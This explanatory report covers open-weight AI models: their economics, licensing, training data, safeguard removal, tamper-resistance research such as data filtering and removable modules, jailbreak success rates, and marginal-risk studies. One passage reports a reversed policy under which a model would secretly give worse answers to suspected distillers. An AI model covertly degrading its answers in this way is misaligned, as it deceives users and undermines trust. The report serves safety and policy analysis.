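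The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI claimed that it reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its cheaper models at the time. Giving it away probably cost OpenAI few sales. A hospital that could not send data to an outside service was not a customer for o4-mini, and could now use an American model instead of DeepSeek's. OpenAI also hoped that people would combine gpt-oss with its hosted models and pay for the stronger ones when they needed them. These are reasons to release good small models regularly, but not to publish GPT-5 or whatever replaces it as OpenAI's top model.

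### Charging for weights that anyone can download

Moonshot has tried to publish a model near the frontier and still be paid for it. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A developer short of computing power loses little by letting other companies serve customers it would have turned away.

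The licence for the weights, released on 27 July, lets Moonshot share in what those other companies earn. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required very successful products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The new one requires companies with revenue of more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

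If inference costs a host $1 per million tokens and Moonshot charges a 30-cent fee, large hosts can't profitably charge less than $1.30, however hard they compete. Moonshot earns its 30 cents without owning any chips. Customers can still choose among many sellers, but competition lowers prices less, and Moonshot can decide which large companies may sell the model. A firm that runs K3 for its own staff doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot, so it is still protected against being cut off.

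### Fitting 2.8 trillion weights into memory

Kimi K3 also shows how much equipment a very large open model needs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the weights, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights and its format as MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights should take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

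Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would barely hold the model at 4 bits per weight. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which takes twelve. It is larger partly because the MXFP4 format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Developers also usually store some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

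The chips also need memory for the text being processed, which can be up to a million tokens long. H200s normally come in servers of eight, so in practice running K3 on them takes two servers, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has about as much. A compressed version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most of the weights in 2.5 bits each and fits on one server of H200s, but compression this strong usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

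K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. Most of the model consists of groups of weights called "experts", and each token goes through 16 of 896. This saves much calculation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

A host with many customers can therefore run K3 far more cheaply than a single user. Suppose sixteen chips rent for $3 an hour each, or $48 in total. One person who receives 50 tokens a second would pay about $267 per million tokens. A host that keeps the same chips busy with hundreds of customers might produce 10,000 tokens a second, at a cost of $1.33 per million. The speeds are invented, but most people with a copy of K3 would still be better off buying answers from a host.

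None of this stops a developer from publishing its weights. If anything, a huge model is commercially safer to publish than a small one, because most users will still need a hosting company, which the developer can charge.

Smaller models are easier to run on one's own computers. Meta says that Muse Spark Open fits in the memory of two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each, and uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token. At 8 bits per weight, that means reading 42 gigabytes per token. Meta says each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person but far too slow for a company with a thousand employees.

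### Training data that the developer can't pass on

The Open Source Initiative notes that a right to train on a text often doesn't include a right to republish it. This applies to contracts as well as copyright law. A newspaper that sells its archive to one AI company for training would struggle to sell it to anyone else if that company put the archive online. Personal data is even harder to release, because European law lets people demand that a company erase information about them, and the company can't erase copies that others have downloaded.

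Publishing the data can also give other people grounds to sue. The Books3 collection of about 190,000 pirated books circulated openly until August 2023, when a Danish anti-piracy group had its main host take it down. Authors could search it for their own names, and several lawsuits relied on it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had kept. A company that has used doubtful material, or is not sure what it has used, is safer publishing nothing about its data. Nvidia, which also offers K3, lists the size of the model's training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed.

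Zuckerberg complains in Meta's essay that American laboratories face many more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he wants the government to loosen them. Meta has an interest in this, since authors sued it too over pirated books. Looser rules on training would not by themselves allow anyone to republish the data.

OLMo is one of two projects that have shown a developer can open its data and still train a useful model. Ai2 trained it on publicly available material, mostly web pages from Common Crawl along with scientific papers and public code, and published the collection. Publishing the data didn't settle who owns each page, so Ai2 still relies on American law being tolerant.

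The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre were stricter with Apertus, which they released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Many websites have a file that tells automatic programs which pages they may collect. The Apertus team applied the instructions that sites gave in early 2025 to copies of those sites going back to 2013, so it also left out old pages whose owners had objected only later. The team also removed personal details such as email addresses, and trained the model to be less likely to repeat long passages word for word.

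The team estimates that honoring the objections removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. Fan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, tested the effect by training small models with and without the pages whose owners objected. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but models trained without the major scientific publishers did worse on biomedical questions.

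Respecting website owners' wishes seems to have done little harm to Apertus's performance. Its larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on tests of general knowledge but was weaker at mathematics and programming, and Llama was more than a year older. OLMo 3, from November 2025, came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size on many reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as much text. But both models have 32 billion weights, and K3 has almost ninety times as many. Money and chips probably explain more of the distance to the frontier than legal caution does, though it is hard to be sure because nobody outside the closed laboratories can measure how much their licensed books and specially commissioned answers improve their models.

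### Keeping the recipe secret

Competitors can benefit even from a hosted model, by collecting its answers and training on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers of closed models can block such accounts. They can also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is especially useful for training. When OpenAI began hiding this reasoning with o1 in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. By contrast, Moonshot's service sends customers K3's reasoning along with each answer.

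A developer that publishes weights gives up these defences. A competitor can then generate as many answers as its chips allow and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. If the model gives Canberra a 90% probability and Sydney 8% after "The capital of Australia is", a student model trained on these probabilities learns both the answer and the most likely mistake.

Developers have tried to prevent distillation with rules. Databricks, a data and AI company, hosts Kimi models under terms that forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which develops Kimi, of distilling Claude. Anthropic went further than Databricks, with a policy under which its model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that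 researchers objected to the secrecy and Anthropic reversed course. Zuckerberg disagrees with Anthropic and defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Publishing a method also spares competitors the cost of the failed experiments behind it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, and that most of it went on experiments rather than the final training of released models. If a laboratory tries a hundred ideas at $5 million each and one works, a competitor who reads about the result can repeat it for $5 million instead of $500 million. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

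Publishing weights does not reveal most of this. Anyone can see from K3's files how the model is built, and Moonshot also published a technical report, but it kept its data mixture and failed experiments private. Companies find open weights more attractive than full openness because they can give a model away and still know better than anyone else how to make the next one.

### Who else could pay?

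If companies publish only what suits them, people who want more openness need developers with another source of money. Ai2, a non-profit founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is the best-established candidate in the United States. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised it $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for open models over five years, or about $30 million a year in total. Ai2 has other income, but OpenAI spent more than 160 times that $30 million on research computing in 2024.

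For Apertus, the Swiss used up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. A standard rule of thumb puts the calculations needed to train a model at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. With 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or eighty times as many.

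Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Ai2, started the ATOM Project in August 2025 to campaign for American open models. It calls for at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more of the best chips. At $2.50 an hour each, 10,000 chips would cost about $220 million a year. Running all year at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for training Grok 4, and it would leave no time for experiments. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, has its own effort, Project Tapestry.

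Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks, wants a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He doesn't name a budget, but he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the largest private laboratories. He hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards ideas the big laboratories overlook. Some probably would find such ideas, but the big laboratories could then read about them and apply them with far more chips.

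These comparisons may make the task look harder than it is. Moonshot and DeepSeek have come within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets than OpenAI's. A follower can skip many failed experiments, so a public laboratory willing to stay six months behind needs much less money than one trying to lead. But part of the Chinese companies' success may come from distilling closed models, which a publicly funded laboratory might not be allowed to do.

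Open models are also hard to fund because they are equally useful to people who did not pay for them. Suppose a model costs $300 million and fifty companies would each gain $20 million from it. Together they would gain $1 billion, so the model is worth making. But no single company would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Governments usually solve this kind of problem with taxes, and Dean Ball thinks a world of open models would end up relying on them.

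### Slower progress, or AI paid for by the state?

Ball advised the White House on AI policy before he became head of strategic futures at OpenAI. After Moonshot unveiled K3, he argued on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in frontier models. He also predicted that if open models dominated, the state would have to provide AI as "digital public infrastructure". He called this "full AI communism" and, as Scientific American reports, "a dystopian hellscape".

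The first claim depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month until an open model matches it, then earns nothing. It needs a six-month lead to break even. With a four-month lead, it loses $1 billion, and its investors may not fund another model. Epoch AI estimated the lag for early 2026 at four months by its generous test and six by raw score, so Ball's concern is plausible.

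But profits do not disappear as soon as an open model catches up. Many of the customers Nagle and Yue studied kept paying for closed models even when cheaper open ones scored just as well. A short lead can also push a company to release a better model sooner, before the profit from the last one runs out. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further, arguing that both of Ball's claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

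*Kimi K3*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, agrees with Ball that open models threaten the frontier laboratories' business, and calls them an "economic Achilles heel". It also notes that Ball personally supports open models but works for a company that has something to lose from them. His employer's interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. People who think AI is advancing too fast might accept every step of the argument and see the result as a benefit.

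Ball's second claim more directly challenges people who favour openness because they fear concentrated power. If no company can recover the cost of training, only governments may have enough money to keep training models, and whoever pays will have a large say in what the models are like. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, replied that open weights decentralise power.

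The Swiss state paid for much of the open model Apertus. It can't stop a critic of the government from running a copy, but it could decline to pay for a successor. If a single government funded all new base models, it would have a great deal of power over what came next, even if it published every one. Each government would have much less power if ten of them funded rival models.

Ball's prediction also depends on private money for open models running out, which had not happened by the end of 2026. Meta could still fund them from advertising, and Moonshot had found a way to charge the companies that host its model. But both companies attached commercial conditions to their largest open models, so relying on private funding made those models less open.

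## What control is lost when a model's weights are published?

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control over what people do with the model. In a July 2026 statement reprinted by IT-Online, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has an interest in this argument. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of Zhipu AI, which publishes the GLM models, largely agrees with him about the loss of control.

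### What a host can do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a developer has when it hosts its own model, and argue that it loses all of them over any downloaded copy. The table groups these powers under five headings.

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | Over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Keeps logs, looks for unusual activity, investigates abuse | None |
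| Limit | Caps use, checks who customers are, closes accounts | None |
| Refuse | Trains the model to refuse and filters requests and answers | The trained refusals remain until somebody removes them; the filters stay behind |
| Update | Corrects the model for every customer at once | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw | Switches the model off | Can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working |

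Further training can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer of an open-weight model usually won't know that somebody has done it. Removing them is more serious when the weights are public, because trained refusals are the only protection that comes with the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how hosts combine refusals with separate filters and monitoring, so a harmful request that gets past one layer may be stopped by the next.

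In the Fable 5 episode of June 2026, Anthropic was able to address a weakness by switching the model off worldwide and bringing it back with a new filter, because it hosted the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model could have published a corrected version, but anyone who wanted to exploit the weakness would have kept the old one.

Most people will use a model as large as Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which can still keep logs, add filters and close accounts, just as the developer could. But a customer who loses an account with one host can go to another, so these controls are only as strong as the least careful host's. Someone who rents machines and runs the model privately avoids the hosts' filters altogether.

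Hosts can also mark text or images as made by AI. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model themselves can remove these marks, which makes it harder to trace a disinformation campaign to its source.

### A decision that works in one direction

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but once it has published them, it can't undo the release. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this significantly hinders casual misuse, but determined people can still get the model from someone who kept it.

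An invented example shows why this asymmetry can justify waiting. Suppose an open model would bring the public benefits worth $10 million a month for two years, but there is a 10% chance that it would also lead to $1 billion of harm. Publishing it at once has an expected value of

$240 million − 0.1 × $1 billion = $140 million.

Now suppose that three months of hosted use would show whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits and publishes only a safe model, the expected value is

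0.9 × $210 million = $189 million,

even if nobody benefits from the hosted service in the meantime. Publishing at once would do more good than harm on average, and waiting would still be better. If the chance of harm is only 1%, publishing at once is worth $230 million and waiting about $208 million. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to delay only if serious harm is reasonably likely and the delay would reveal it. If a few months of hosting would teach the developer nothing, the public just loses a few months of benefits.

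A published model becomes less useful as better ones replace it, but it remains just as capable of helping people cause harm. The danger declines only if people get better at defending themselves.

### Judging a model by its most dangerous version

Testers can reasonably evaluate a hosted model with its safeguards on, but they have to judge an open model by the most that a skilled actor could get out of it. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still contain the requested information, and anyone who downloads the model can spend as long as they like trying to extract it.

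Toh and Jain argue that people can learn little about a model's adapted versions by testing the original, and that nobody has to test those versions before people use them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may accidentally make it less safe.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned versions of the model for harmful tasks and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such tests are still uncommon, and nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously. Even if the developer's own experts fail to get something dangerous out of a model, others may succeed with a better method or with software that does not exist yet.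 Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open models, so that a lower level of dangerous capability already counts as a warning. They reason that the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open model because nobody controls it centrally after release.

The worst case also depends on who has the means to bring it about. Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering such models takes many chips and much expertise. This requirement offers some protection against amateurs but less against organised criminals, who could easily pay the $48 an hour that sixteen chips cost in the earlier example, although altering a model of that size is harder than running it. Even the most dangerous version of a small model that translates recipes is not very dangerous, so the principle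 is no argument against open models in general.

### Defences added after training

Developers could publish stronger models with less risk if they could make safeguards that survive further training, a property researchers call tamper resistance. One approach is unlearning, or training a finished model to suppress what it knows about a dangerous subject.

So far, such defences have not lasted long. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, in which the best ones withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Developers often claim that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of a common test, since each team chooses its own attacks and measures. It offers a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering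 to 21 open-weight models. A common test should at least make it harder for a team to pick only attacks that its own defence survives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that large developers have begun to use some tamper-resistant techniques in their releases, but that retraining can still disable the safeguards. It also finds that researchers struggle to measure how well a defence would hold up against a real attacker.

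The likely reason is that these methods leave dangerous knowledge in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says of refusals and filters. Someone who removes a refusal only has to change how the model responds. If the model never learned the subject, that person has to find good material and train the model on it, which is harder.

### Leaving dangerous material out

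*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this idea. It compares several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some of the models learned from data without most of the biology text that could help somebody make a weapon.

To find that text, they first searched every document for terms typical of research on the subject. They kept every document with at most one such term, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, had a small AI model check the documents with two or more terms and removed only those it judged to be about the subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

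They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model can't compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. On tests of other subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

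The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Defences added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than the ability to run more steps. The fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

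The main limit is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. Given a summary of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, did prevent this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the defences held against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

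The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could also just read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a model as weak as theirs, but a much stronger one could read hundreds of papers, explain them to someone without the training to understand them, and point out which steps had gone wrong. Filtering may therefore offer the least protection in the models that worry people most, although nobody has published a comparable experiment at the frontier.

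Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Two other teams removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or obedient without any precise knowledge. Computer security may be a difficult case, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

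The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the *Singapore Consensus* both report the tenfold advantage of filtering, but their only source for it is this study. Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, also led the review that found other defences so short-lived. This overlap makes later work by a different group more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt either result.

Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI says in its documentation for gpt-oss that it removed harmful material, especially about biological hazards. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are very secretive about this filtering. Without knowing what a company removed, outsiders can't tell whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject or just refuses to discuss it.

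### Knowledge in a removable module

A filtered model is also less useful to people with good reasons to ask about viruses. A developer that wants one version for the public and another for vaccine researchers would have to train two models. In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, described a way to get both versions from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls it Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM.

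The developer first adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to every layer of the model, one module for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works in the usual way. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next token, but the resulting updates are made mostly or entirely to the module. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

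The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the model did about as well as before on general text. It also resisted hostile retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data. A model treated with an unlearning method for comparison regained almost all the removed knowledge, which supports *Deep Ignorance*'s finding that defences added later are shallow. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

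GRAM even did better than filtering when half of the training text had no topic label. A filter misses an unlabelled virology paper, so the whole model learns from it, but under GRAM much of what the model learns from the paper still ends up in the virology module. This could matter a great deal in practice, since nobody can label the whole web accurately.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module set the larger models back further relative to models of the same size trained on everything, but they still had more knowledge of the deleted subject than the smaller ones. Kimi K3 is 560 times as large as the largest model tested, so the results may not carry over. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do tasks, and have not yet turned one into a working assistant. Anthropic has not used the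 method in Claude and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei mentions this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to approved customers as a hosted service. If the developer only wanted to publish one safe model, ordinary filtering would work for about the same price. GRAM is commercially attractive because the developer could also keep the version that drug companies would pay for.

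### Closed models fail too

People who favour open weights reply that hosting protects much less than its defenders suggest. Users regularly get around the safeguards of closed models. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when given ten attempts.

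If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, each attempt succeeds about 6.7% of the time. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can keep trying. If a host instead has a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and closes the account when it does, the chance of success within ten attempts falls from 50% to 25%. The 20% is invented, and an attacker with several accounts would do better. But a host can catch more attempts by monitoring more closely, and after a successful attack it can fix the weakness for all users.

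Companies that host a model don't always notice misuse quickly. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers for distillation. Monitoring eventually revealed the operation but did not prevent it.

Closed weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights up to December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the security improvements it describes as critical would take years.

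The risk of theft weakens the case for keeping a model closed, but theft usually gives fewer people access to it than publication does. A government that steals a frontier model has good reason to keep it secret. The possibility of theft by a powerful state is therefore a poor argument for giving the same model to amateurs. A leak onto the open internet is as bad as publication. It may be worse, because the developer may not have prepared the model for release by filtering the data or testing altered versions.

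Publishing a model's weights can also make other companies' safeguards less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Krikorian has a more basic objection to the idea that a developer can revoke access to a dangerous model. He writes that revocation is part of the API contract and applies only to the developer's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Many of the strongest open models also come from companies largely outside the American government's reach. Amodei partly agrees. In the statement, he opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models because those businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack.

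Krikorian is right about models that are already public. If Anthropic closes somebody's account, that person can still download Kimi K3, so the closure does very little to prevent misuse that K3 can support. His argument is much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model better than every open one. As long as the weights stay private, anyone who wants to misuse the model has to become a customer, steal it or wait for an open model to catch up. On Epoch AI's estimates for early 2026, that wait would average about four to six months. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

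## How much danger does an open release add?

Someone planning a cyberattack can already use Kimi K3, a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. Another open model adds danger only if it lets people do harm they couldn't do with existing tools, or do the same harm more easily. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release. Much of the dispute about the danger of open models is over how large the marginal risk is and what to compare the release with.

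### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way of assessing marginal risk that they adapted from computer security. As a subtraction,

marginal risk = harm expected with the release − harm expected without it.

Both amounts take account of the tools criminals already have and the defences that already exist. The framework asks an analyst to

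1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources,
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models,
3. describe the defences that exist without them,
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk,
5. judge how easily people could defend against the addition,
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

An open model may write convincing fraudulent emails, but if spam filters catch them as often as they catch those written by people, the model adds little to fraud.

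Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that those studies could still be right. A lack of good evidence that open models add risk also doesn't show that the added risk is small.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people can adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a phone, and some had already used models this way against real victims. The clearest harm in their analysis came from small, cheap models that were far from the frontier.

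The added danger depends on whether a developer compares publishing a model with keeping it private or with offering it as a hosted service, whose safeguards also fail. Several of the authors worked for organisations that favour openness, such as Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but a critic of open models could use the same method. As the authors acknowledge, the method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover harms that nobody has thought of. It also relies on evidence that may arrive only after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

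### A baseline that moves

Suppose the chance of a disastrous attack in any one year is 1.0%, and five open models come out one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points. A regulator that objects only to additions above 0.25 points would allow all five, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The yearly chance would reach 2.0%, and the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would rise from about 10% to about 18%.

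Competition between developers makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the second will publish three months after the first. The first can say that its release only brings the extra 0.2 points forward by three months, which amounts to 0.05 points in all. The second can say that its release adds nothing, since an equally capable model is already out. Both are correct, yet the yearly chance would have stayed 0.2 points lower if neither had published. "Somebody else will publish it anyway" can therefore be true for every developer and still be a poor guide for them as a group.

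The baseline can also fall. If software makers fix the flaws a model can find, publishing that model a year later may add almost no risk.

OpenAI's researchers raised the problem of the moving baseline in a study done before the company released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them causing a clear jump in risk.

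### The worst version of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether that would go beyond what other models already offered. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

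They compared these versions with three open models of the time (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who has bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

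On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on every cyber security test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

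OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not alter the rival open models in the same way and so probably underestimated them. However, they admit that an attacker with more data or better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss. The model was probably also not far below the High level in biology. A month before releasing it, OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

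The finding about marginal risk also depended on which open models were available in August 2025. A developer repeating the study now would compare its model with Kimi K3 instead of Kimi K2. It could release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and again report only a small increase in risk.

### Novices in a laboratory

The biology tests consisted of written questions, and someone who can get good answers to them may still fail in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

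Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though chance could explain that difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

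The headline result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than comparing 5.2% with 6.6%, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were.

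GPT-5 was among the strongest models the trial's participants had, and they got it only in August, more than halfway through. Kimi K2.6, an open model that anyone can now download, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The index does not establish that Kimi K2.6 is about as good at biology, but if it is, then judging by the trial, publishing a model of that level probably gives novices a modest amount of help.

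The trial is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3 and later models, or about people who already have laboratory training. The participants were also not very skilled at using AI. For instance, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so people outside it would face obstacles that the participants did not.

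Another limit is that the trial measured only how often people succeed once they try. The number of attacks also depends on how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure. If a free, private model raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 and also led twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would rise by a factor of 2.8.

### How soon open models catch up in cyberattacks

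Models' abilities are easier to measure in cyber security, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

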